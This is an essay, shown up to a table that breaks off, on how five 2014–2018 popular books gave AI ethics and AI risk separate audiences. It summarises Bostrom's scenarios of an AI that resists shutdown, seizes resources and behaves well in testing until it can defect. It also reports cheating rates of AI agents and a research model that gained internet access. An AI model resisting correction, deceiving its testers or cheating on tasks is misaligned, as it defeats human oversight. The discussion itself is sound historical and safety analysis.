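# The popular books of 2014–2019 that gave AI ethics and AI risk separate publics

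## The five books and the two concerns they carried

Five books published between July 2014 and February 2018 described the dangers of artificial intelligence to general readers. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, warned of machines that did not yet exist and that people might be unable to control. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, and *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by the information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble, covered software that was already sorting job applicants, welfare claimants and search results.

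AI ethics is the research community concerned with discrimination, opacity and unaccountable power in automated systems already in use. AI risk is the concern that very capable future AI could escape human control and cause catastrophe, and the research community that formed around it is called AI safety.

### A wrong goal and a failed test

Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Its only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when he wrote. More computing power would help, so the machine sets out to get more, and its goal sets no limit on how much. Eventually it turns the Earth into "computronium", a hypothetical material arranged for computation. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could then not finish the calculation.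 Nobody meant any harm, but the goal its makers gave it left out almost everything they cared about.

The other case is real. Kyle Behm, a young American, had left college for treatment of bipolar disorder. When he was ready to return, he applied for a part-time job at Kroger, a grocery chain where a friend worked and had offered to vouch for him. He never got an interview. Kroger screened applicants with a personality test, part of a selection system from the workforce company Kronos, and the system had marked Behm red. He learned this only because his friend told him. When his father, a lawyer, asked about the questions, Behm said some resembled ones he had answered in hospital. His father sued. The case was likely to depend on whether the test counted as a medical examination, which the Americans with Disabilities Act would have prohibited.

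O'Neil tells this story in her book and again in *The Age of the Algorithm*, an episode of the design podcast 99% Invisible. In the episode, she also objects that vendors sell the same test to any business that will buy it, so a person who fails at one shop may fail at the next for the same reason and never learn what it was.

In both failures, a system works towards something its designers could specify (a proof, a personality score) instead of what people wanted (a useful tool, a good employee). But the cases differ in nearly everything a campaigner or donor would want to know. Behm was an identifiable person with an employer to sue and a statute to sue under. The people in Bostrom's story have no remedy once the machine exists, so the work has to be done beforehand, without any observed cases. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics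 Research*, describe how the two fields diagnose problems differently as a result. Safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame social and technical systems that encode old inequalities and spread them.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how rarely the two groups work together. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined people from the same community. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score how 3,536 papers from the two fields treated the other side. It rated 95.4% as disengaged, and only 32 were attempts to discredit the other side. Much of this disengagement is probably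 ordinary specialisation, since an engineer testing a credit model for bias has little reason to mention superintelligence.

These figures show that the separation exists, but not where it came from. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their ethics papers from two conferences that began in 2018, when all five books were in print or about to be. For the earlier years there are only histories. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) argue that both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, which is also when the books came out. They trace AI safety to the ideas of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the extinction risk from AI in 2008. They trace AI ethics to older research on the social effects of algorithms, and say it gained momentum once working systems began to do visible harm.

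### The books and their publishers

| Book | Author | Profession | Publisher | Month of publication | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, University of Oxford | Oxford University Press | July 2014 (US: September) | A machine far more capable than people would be very hard to control, so its makers must solve that problem before they build it. |
| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | Cathy O'Neil | Mathematician and data scientist, formerly a hedge-fund analyst | Crown | September 2016 | Secret and widespread scoring models do most damage to the poor, under a false appearance of objectivity. |
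| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | Physicist, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Knopf | August 2017 | Superhuman AI is possible, and people should work out now how to keep it safe and what future they want from it. |
| *Automating Inequality* | Virginia Eubanks | Political scientist, University at Albany | St. Martin's | January 2018 | Public agencies use data mining and predictive models in ways that police and punish poor people. |
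| *Algorithms of Oppression* | Safiya Umoja Noble | Information scholar, formerly in advertising and marketing | New York University Press | February 2018 | Search engines reproduce racism and sexism, above all against women of colour. |

The authors' backgrounds gave readers different reasons to believe them. O'Neil had built predictive models at the hedge fund D.E. Shaw, according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, and later at startups. Noble had spent fifteen years in advertising and marketing, the trade that pays for web search. Eubanks had been affected by an automated system herself. According to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Automating Inequality*, she describes a medical claim of her own from 2015 that a computer flagged as possible fraud and that took her considerable time to clear. No one had built or encountered a superintelligence, so Bostrom and Tegmark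 had no comparable experience to draw on and had to persuade through arguments and scenarios.

The difference between academic and popular publishing does not by itself explain why these books had separate publics. Two of the five publishers are university presses, one for each concern, and three are trade houses, which sell to general readers through ordinary bookshops. The type of publisher also does not predict the readership very well. Bostrom's book, published by Oxford, reached seventeenth place on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014. New York University Press priced the hardback of Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* at $89, a price for libraries, but the paperback at $28, according to the listing in *Leonardo*'s review of the book. Knopf charged the same $28 for *Life 3.0*.

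### What readers could already find

Each warning was in print before the book that made it famous. In October 2013, nine months before Bostrom's book, the American writer and documentary maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention* with Thomas Dunne Books, a trade imprint. Barrat explained how a machine with human-level ability might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and why they could then neither control it nor predict its actions. He drew on interviews with Yudkowsky and with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to such machines.

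Barrat argued that any sufficiently complex system with a goal will tend to preserve itself and gather resources. The psychologist Gary Marcus promptly objected in *The New Yorker* that existing AI showed no such drives, though he allowed that machines' goals might change as they grew smarter and thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Their exchange anticipated much of the later argument over *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's reception is also harder to explain by the idea alone, because Barrat's book had already been on sale for most of a year.

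Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* belongs on the other side. Harvard University Press published it in January 2015, after Bostrom's book and before O'Neil's. Pasquale, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued that internet and finance companies watch the public closely while keeping their own methods secret, and that they profit from the imbalance. He saw transparency as only a first step, and wanted these companies' key decisions to be fair, nondiscriminatory and open to criticism.

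O'Neil was writing her own book when she read Pasquale's, and for a while she feared that it would make hers "entirely moot". *The Black Box Society by Frank Pasquale* (2015), a post on her blog mathbabe, explains why it did not. She thought Pasquale wrote for a more academic and technical audience, and his proposals seemed meant for lawyers who knew the current law and needed arguments to improve it. He wrote about secrecy as a form of power, while she was writing about the models themselves. The post is small but good evidence, because O'Neil wrote it twenty months before her book appeared, when she had no later reputation to protect. She saw readers whom nobody had yet addressed, though the argument already existed. Some of the personal ties behind it existed too, since she calls Pasquale a friend and mentions that they had discussed his book. Three years later, he endorsed Eubanks's book.

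### What it takes to build a constituency

A constituency consists of the readers, funders, journalists and officials who take up a cause and whom its advocates can call on for support. Readers who agree with a book but do nothing further are only an audience. Books can help build a constituency by giving strangers the same examples and vocabulary, reporters an author to call, and donors something to hand to a colleague they want to persuade.

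The usual example of a book that did more is *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies and spent thirty-one months on the best-seller list, and the Environment & Society Portal's *Silent Spring* credits it with helping to turn an older conservation movement into modern environmentalism. The sociologists Meyer and Rohlinger (2012), in *Big Books and Social Movements*, dispute stories of this kind. They examined the standard accounts of four American movements, each traced to a famous book, and concluded that such accounts leave out what governments and political organisations did. Meyer put it more bluntly in a comment beneath Dreier (2012), *How Rachel Carson and Michael Harrington Changed the World*, writing that "there are more effective things to do than writing." In a passage reproduced on the site Backspace, Meyer and Rohlinger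 explain that the stories last because they resemble the way an individual becomes an activist, by reading something and changing her mind, and because they let interested parties leave out the awkward parts of a movement's past.

This is a strong reason against crediting Bostrom with starting AI safety, or O'Neil with starting AI ethics, merely because their books came early and sold well. It may be a weaker objection to the more modest claim that a book could settle how outsiders picture a movement it didn't start. According to The Society Pages' summary of Meyer and Rohlinger, books more often play a symbolic role in collective memory. A group's public identity is made largely of what people remember and repeat about it.

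Four kinds of evidence bear on whether that happened, and all are incomplete. The first is readership. Sales, best-seller lists and library holdings give some idea of how many people a book reached, but they do not show whether buyers finished it or already agreed with the author. They are weaker still as evidence of separate publics, because sales totals for two books do not show how many people bought both.

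Donations are better evidence of a book's influence in one respect, because a gift costs the giver money and usually leaves a record of who gave it and when. But the donor's motive is hard to establish, since a donor who praises a book may have known its author for years, and may have chosen the cause before the book came out. Comparing donations to the two sides is also risky, because a university that pays a sociologist to study welfare software supports AI ethics without donating to it.

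Press coverage shows which danger journalists had in mind when they wrote about AI and whom they thought worth asking, but it also reflects how hard a publisher worked to get it. For Tegmark's book, Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center* offered reporters favourable reviews, a telephone number for interviews and a five-city author tour including San Francisco and Seattle. Endorsements need the same caution. Those for Eubanks come from, among others, the writer Naomi Klein, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts and Malkia Cyril of the Center for Media Justice. They are good evidence of the readers her publisher hoped to reach, but they don't show whether those people read the book.

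The remaining evidence is adoption by teachers and officials, which comes closest to showing that a book was put to use but is often weaker than it looks. Hayden (2017) reviewed *Weapons of Math Destruction* for the Mathematical Association of America, whose library committee suggested that undergraduate mathematics libraries consider buying it. A University of Virginia library guide also lists the book. This shows that students could find O'Neil's book, but not that anyone taught it.

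The books' influence on officials and companies is hard to establish because other causes could explain the same decisions, as Behm's case shows. In December 2017 the hardware chain Lowe's changed its online screening to give people with mental health disabilities a fairer chance, and the Bazelon Center (2017), a legal advocacy group that worked with the company, announced the change. O'Neil's book had made such tests notorious fifteen months earlier and may have influenced the decision. But the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported Behm's complaints against Kroger and six other companies in September 2014, in *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, and had quoted a question from the Lowe's test. The complaints, the press report and the advocacy group would all have existed without her book.

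The five books may have caused the separation between AI ethics and AI risk, deepened an existing one, or made an existing one visible to outsiders. If they caused it, the authors' circles and supporters should look mixed before 2014 and distinct afterwards. If they deepened it, there should be two circles from the start, and readers should later have used one side's book as a reason to dismiss the other side. If they only made it visible, the people, money and institutions should already have been separate, and the books should have given outsiders names and faces to associate with each side. Barrat's interviews with Yudkowsky and O'Neil's friendship with Pasquale are some evidence against the books having caused the separation. The books' role may also differ between the two communities, since Bo and colleagues trace AI safety to Bostrom's writing but attribute the rise of AI ethics to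 the harms themselves.

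## What Superintelligence argued in 2014, and what its critics answered

"Control problem" is Bostrom's name for the task of making a superintelligence do what its makers would want. In *Superintelligence* he argues that the problem is very hard, that people will probably get only one chance to solve it, and that they should start work long before anyone can build such a machine. His argument is a chain of separate claims, and his first critics attacked different ones.

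### A fast transition and a single winner

Bostrom considers five routes to an intellect far beyond the human one. Programmers might write an AI. Engineers might scan a human brain in fine detail and run the result on a computer, which he calls whole brain emulation. Parents might select embryos for intelligence, surgeons might connect brains to computers, or better networks and institutions might make humanity as a whole smarter. He thinks AI is the most plausible route, but the number of routes also matters, because if one is blocked, the others remain open.

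A digital mind would start with large physical advantages. Transistors in 2014 already switched more than a million times faster than neurons fire, and a program's owner can copy and edit it. Brundage's mostly admiring 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, highlights a comparison Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, AI could pass through the whole range of human intelligence quickly, with little warning.

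How quickly depends on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At first the developers supply the effort, but a capable enough system could do AI research itself, and past what Bostrom calls the crossover point it would supply most of the effort. From then on, optimisation power grows with intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and the system improves only at a steady rate. The speed of the transition therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to improve a machine of roughly human ability, which nobody could measure in 2014 because no such machine existed. Bostrom thinks the transition is more likely to take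 days, months or a few years than decades, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

If the transition to superintelligence takes decades, competitors can copy the leader and governments can react, but if it takes a week, the first project may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to impose its goals on the whole world.

Many researchers doubted this part of the argument, and Brundage reports the objections of three. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate tasks, so it can't be improved in one place, and no single project could plausibly outrun all the others. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suspected that rising complexity might stall research, and that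 it could also explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their large brains.

Events so far fit Hanson's view better than Bostrom's. In late 2026 several companies have models of broadly similar strength, and the best Chinese ones are only months behind. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so a version of Bostrom's feedback loop is running, but it still depends heavily on people for ideas. The research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. None of this refutes Bostrom, whose prediction is about what happens after the crossover. Bengio's wall, if it exists, must be well above the level people had in mind in 2015.

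### The paperclip factory

Superintelligence also argues for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage gives the example of an agent as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a goal would be odd in a person, but it doesn't contradict the agent's intelligence, because intelligence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are.

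The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means are useful for very different goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Each would help an agent that wants to cure malaria as well as one that wants to count blades of grass.

Bostrom's best-known example combines all these claims, and each step depends on a different one. A company puts an AI in charge of a factory and gives it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the Earth into paperclips, and then larger and larger parts of the universe.

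| Step | Premise that carries it | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI improves until it far surpasses people. | Fast transition | People notice trouble and correct it between versions. |
| No rival or government can stop it. | Decisive strategic advantage | Others contain the damage. |
| It still aims only at paperclips. | Orthogonality | Greater intelligence brings better goals. |
| It seizes materials and blocks attempts to switch it off. | Instrumental convergence | It works with the steel it has. |
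| People die, since they are in the way and consist of usable matter. | A goal that leaves out human life | It stops where its makers would want. |

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 write-up by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was considering the subject, attributes the danger to an AI pursuing a flawed goal exactly as written, not to its misunderstanding the instructions. A superintelligent factory manager would know that its owners had wanted a profitable stationery business, but it would have no reason to care.

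Bostrom argued that an obvious repair, asking for exactly one million paperclips, would fail. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a sceptical review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, retells Bostrom's example of a machine that makes the million and then uses up the universe checking that it counted correctly. The request limits the number of paperclips but not the effort, and one more check always makes success slightly more certain.

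Bostrom's other example was a machine that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof settling it, found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The absence of a catastrophe is not evidence against Bostrom's argument, because he imagined a system with no other final goal and with enough power to take whatever it could use, and Claude met neither condition. The proof supports his argument only by showing that a machine can do mathematics of this kind.

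Most of the book's second half is about preventing such outcomes. Bostrom sorts the methods into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its makers might seal it off from the world, weaken it deliberately, reward it for cooperation or install tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals. The makers might write rules directly, give it modest ambitions, have it work out what people would want on reflection, or enhance a mind that already has decent motives.

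Bostrom finds weaknesses in all of them. One reason is that a machine with bad goals would have an incentive to behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in testing proves little. He calls this problem the treacherous turn. Brundage thought Bostrom was better at showing why simple solutions fail than at offering solutions that an engineer could soon use.

### The reader Bostrom had in mind

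The book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl, which could help with the nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, suggests that they first learn to tame owls. The others think that finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, but they have no owl to practise on and fear that the flock will return too soon. Bostrom dedicates the book "to Scronkfinkle and his followers".

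Bostrom wrote for readers like these few sparrows. In the preface, he says he had in mind "an earlier time-slice of myself" and admits that this could be a narrow group. He hopes his work will help other investigators reach the frontier sooner. He also warns that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and makes fun of his own hedging by listing the "possibly", "might" and "it seems" scattered through the text. The book is closer to a research agenda than to a manifesto. A mathematically minded reader could finish it with a dozen unsolved problems to work on, but without a company to boycott or an official to write to.

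The fable also assumes that the whole flock would gain from a tame owl and suffer from a wild one. A reader who had Kyle Behm's trouble with a personality test would want to know which sparrows owned the owl and whether it was already harming the others.

Bostrom knew about automated systems already in use. His first chapter describes software that approves or declines credit card transactions, face recognition at border crossings and a US State Department system with over 75 million photographs. He calls Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built. But he lists these systems to show how far the technology had come, and he does not discuss in his survey whom they wrongly refuse or misidentify. The table of contents lists a section on wages and unemployment, but no section title concerns discrimination.

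He gives more space to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A large seller's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to how easily the market seemed to absorb them. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which drove up trading volume. The seller's program treated the volume as a sign of a healthy market and sold faster. At the lowest point, shares had lost a trillion dollars in value, though prices soon began to recover after an automatic five-second halt.

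Bostrom's lesson is that sensible people can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following it when the assumption fails. Trading volume was a proxy here, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies are central to O'Neil's case against scoring systems, published two years later. Bostrom describes the same mechanism in a system already in use, but he calls the episode a digression and the threat "fundamentally different" from the one that concerns him.

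Bostrom had already made that distinction in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the ethical problems of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of current automation. He regarded the two as separate subjects but was not indifferent to the second, since he and Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that algorithms which take over social judgements should be transparent and open to audit. In the book's acknowledgements he thanks Yudkowsky, Tegmark, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, which suggests that he also already had a circle of his own. Both the earlier paper and the acknowledgements count against the idea that the popular books created the division.

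### Consciousness, and the harms nobody answered

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, reviewed *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He was famous for a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging symbols. Searle thought computers were always in that man's position. He argued that they have no beliefs, desires or motives, so a superintelligence that maliciously sets out to destroy people is impossible.

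Searle granted that consciousness makes no difference to whether a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, which seems to undermine his argument. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, answered that the danger lies in a machine's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, made the same reply at greater length in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). The article points to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of defective code, without anyone intending harm. It also quotes a note in which Bostrom says he makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine would have true intentionality, which Searle thought computers lacked.

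Searle's objection therefore does not answer the book's argument. It has become less reassuring since, because Claude found its proof whether or not it understood any of it. Whether machines can be conscious is still an open question, but it bears more on how people should treat them than on whether they are safe.

A month later Edge, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and invited replies. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called the fear of superintelligence a religious story that engineers had attached to useful techniques. He argued that if someone found a way to print cheap killer drones, it would hardly matter whether terrorists or software sent them out. He thought society should control the physical device, because it does the harm.

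Several replies attacked positions Bostrom didn't hold. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the whole worry rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a clever robot would want to depose its masters, and accused the pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) answered that Pinker had just endorsed orthogonality. A machine needs no urge to dominate if control of the world is useful for nearly any goal it might have.

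The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, put the positive case to the Edge contributors more precisely. If a system adjusts *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible, as it was for King Midas when he got what he asked for. Russell's version doesn't depend on the paperclip example or an intelligence explosion, and it applies to a badly designed hiring test nearly as well as to a superintelligence.

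But Lanier had argued that talk of an autonomous AI hid the people whose work it used and the companies that profited. Translation software worked, he pointed out, because it drew every day on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them and were losing their livelihoods. He also said that recommendation systems had influenced people's choices for so long that nobody could tell whether they were measuring tastes or manipulating them.

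This complaint is much closer to the later ethics books than to Searle, and Bostrom's defenders did not answer it. MIRI responded to Lanier in a footnote that compared his point about drones to saying that humans rule the planet because of their muscles. The footnote did not mention the translators, and for MIRI's purposes it did not need to, because a harm to translators is no objection to an argument about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy read the Edge discussion as broadly representative of the case against AI risk and found it largely unconvincing. So a complaint about existing systems had come up during the debate over Bostrom's book, and the people weighing that debate treated it as irrelevant. Lanier's claim that no algorithm was good enough to be dangerous has aged badly, but his complaint about unpaid contributors still applies because general models now learn from enormous quantities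 of other people's writing.

### Davis on power, morals and the off switch

Davis, who taught at New York University, had read the book closely and thought its opening chapters were the best survey of their subject he had seen, but he disagreed with the rest. Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity in his equations, and Davis argued that the expectation of a fast transition depends on this simplification. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power, since an elephant has a far larger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. He added that a faster machine can do only what a slower one could eventually do.

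MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Bostrom had offered the equations only as illustrations, and that saving time is the advantage at issue. Artificial scientists working a million times faster than people would do about 115 years' thinking in an hour. That's a fair answer about thinking, though MIRI conceded that some discoveries also need slow physical equipment, such as a particle accelerator. Davis's doubt about a single scale looks sound in 2026, when the same models can help prove famous theorems but do badly at inventing a training method. His doubt weakens any neat forecast of the transition more than it weakens the claim that machines could become dangerous.

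Davis's most original objection was that giving a machine human values, which Bostrom thought extremely hard, was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider right and wrong. Its makers could then choose some admirable people who were already dead, so that the machine could not influence them, and instruct it to do nothing that most of those people would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI answered that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it.

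Each side turned out to be partly right. Davis expected moral understanding to come with general ability, and current models can discuss right and wrong fluently, but their conduct is much less even. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios, and found rates from 0.8% of runs for the best model to 62.8% for the worst. Understanding did not solve the problem, but some developers have evidently got much further than others, so it is not hopeless.

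Davis also thought an off switch "very easily done". He proposed building a device into the machine, where the machine could not reach it, that would cut the power on a signal. He even suggested a small grenade. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence would foresee the switch and act normally until the switch no longer mattered. For present systems, Davis has a good case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central control that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company had paused its most advanced training that September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, so someone still has to notice a problem in time. Davis accepted that something can always go wrong. He had no objection to halting research well short of human-level AI, and in that respect he was more willing than Bostrom to restrict the technology.

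### The book that commentators argued with

Brundage complained that the press often misdescribed Bostrom and his famous endorsers. Opinion writers tried to refute Musk and Bill Gates by listing what current AI could not do. But Bostrom had never said that superintelligence was close. He says in the preface that a coming breakthrough is "no part of the argument", and he argues for starting early because the control problem is difficult. Even Searle, who was reviewing the book, took it to be a warning about an "impending apocalypse".

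Bostrom expected human-level AI later than many specialists did. In a survey of the most-cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10% chance of it by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and he thought these figures gave too little probability to later dates. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which MIRI's director wrote in December 2014, reports that the same researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. If Bostrom was wrong about timing, he probably expected progress to come too late. He guessed that a program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, less than two years after the book came out.

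Brundage had a different kind of reservation, writing that AI already affected billions of people every day, so it might be important to design and govern it more democratically whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

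## How Superintelligence reached donors, founders and reporters, 2014–2016

*Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain on 3 July 2014. By then the *Financial Times* had put it at the top of its summer science reading list, according to *Superintelligence recommended by Financial Times* (2014), from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom had founded in 2005 and directed. Over the next two years the book reached more influential readers, including two billionaires, a large foundation and several writers with huge audiences. Some of them had known Bostrom's circle before the book existed, so the book's own influence is hard to isolate.

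### Musk, Gates and Altman

The recommendation that most people heard about came on 3 August from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced the two messages that Musk posted on Twitter that day. In the first, Musk called the book "worth reading", said people should be "super careful with AI", and added that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought this increasingly likely. (A boot loader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to a larger one.)

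Two weeks later the book was among the top 25 nonfiction e-books on the *New York Times* list, ahead of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (2014). It ranked seventeenth on the paper's science list for the same month. Those are good results for a dense work of philosophy, though neither list is the paper's main one for hardbacks. The timing suggests that Musk increased sales considerably, since the American edition was not due until 1 September. But British newspapers had reviewed the book in July, and nobody can say how it would have sold without him.

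Bostrom had thanked Musk in the book's acknowledgements, so its most valuable endorsement came from someone who already had a connection with the author. Musk also had his own worries about AI. Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015) reports that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, and quotes him telling students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

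Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed concern in January 2015, when he answered questions from the public on Reddit. He wrote that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that the worry would come later. On 29 March, in a public conversation in China with Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, he said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. Gates was impatient with people who denied that there was a problem. "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" he is quoted as asking in *The Doomsday Invention*, a long *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015).

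Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts on machine intelligence in early 2015. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a bracketed aside, he called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The post's argument is largely Bostrom's. Altman wrote that a machine need not hate people to wipe them out, just as people wash their hands without any ill will towards bacteria.

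Altman also said that he had meant to write only the second post, about what to do. He added the first after a few people read his drafts and he realized he had to explain why anyone should be afraid. So half a year after Musk's message, the head of Silicon Valley's best-known startup programme could not assume that even people he knew well enough to show drafts had accepted the argument, or perhaps even heard it.

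In December 2015 Musk and Altman became co-chairs of a new research organisation, OpenAI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on a blog popular among people concerned about AI risk, introduces the news with a story that ends with both hemispheres destroyed, and quotes the interview in which they explained their plan. Musk said that the choice was between many AIs and a small number, and that "we think probably many is good". Altman wanted AI that gave power to individuals and was freely available. Their plan addresses Bostrom's fear that a single project might gain control of everything. It does much less about his other fear, that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the right goals, because a thousand systems with bad goals are not obviously safer than one.

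Musk and Altman, two of the book's most famous admirers, took its warning as a reason to build AI themselves. Their approach resembled that of the sparrows in Bostrom's fable, who wanted to find an owl first and tame it later. Musk and Altman would have said, with some justice, that other people were already trying to build AI and that careful builders were better than careless ones. The book had not settled how to respond, so people who agreed entirely about the danger could still disagree about the remedy.

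### Ten million dollars

Musk also provided the first large sum of money. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston led by Max Tegmark, for research on keeping AI beneficial. In its 2015 write-up of the field, Open Philanthropy put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift would have paid for both for about five years. Around 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million from it.

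*Superintelligence* may well have persuaded Musk to give sooner or to give more, but it did not introduce him to the cause. Although the dates would allow the book to have led to his message on Twitter and then to his donation, the people involved already knew one another. Bostrom had thanked both Tegmark and Musk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, had helped to found the Future of Life Institute and was discussing MIRI's work with charity researchers in 2011. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom's institute helped to evaluate the applications for Musk's money and soon afterwards itself received $1.5 million from him for a policy unit.

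MIRI's income is weak evidence against the idea that *Superintelligence* set off a surge in donations. The institute raised $1,237,557 in 2014, slightly less than in 2013. But the 2013 total included one exceptional gift of about $525,000, so ordinary giving must have risen considerably. The book was on sale for only half of 2014, so it may or may not have contributed to the increase.

The first call for proposals was also broader than Bostrom's book. Alongside the control of advanced systems, it invited work on autonomous weapons, liability for harm caused by autonomous machines, privacy under constant surveillance and how a society with few jobs might flourish. An applicant could have won money without mentioning superintelligence. Employers and courts were already scoring people by computer. The organisers meant the programme to be wide, but the topics that Open Philanthropy listed from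 the call did not include discrimination, the subject that O'Neil would make famous a year later.

### The donor who changed his mind

Open Philanthropy's reasons are easier to trace than Musk's because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, wrote them down. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how he went from sceptic to advocate, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives a much longer account. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell's partnership with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were both close to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers by estimates of how much good they do.

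For years Karnofsky had reasoned that experts would be worried if AI risk were serious, and that since few were, they probably had good reasons they had not bothered to publish. He thought the main one was that MIRI assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, which pursues a goal by acting in the world. Karnofsky thought engineers might instead build tools, which work out an answer and leave the decision to a person, as a map program suggests a route but does not drive the car.

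| Date | What happened | The book's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Acquaintances introduce Karnofsky to Yudkowsky's ideas. | None |
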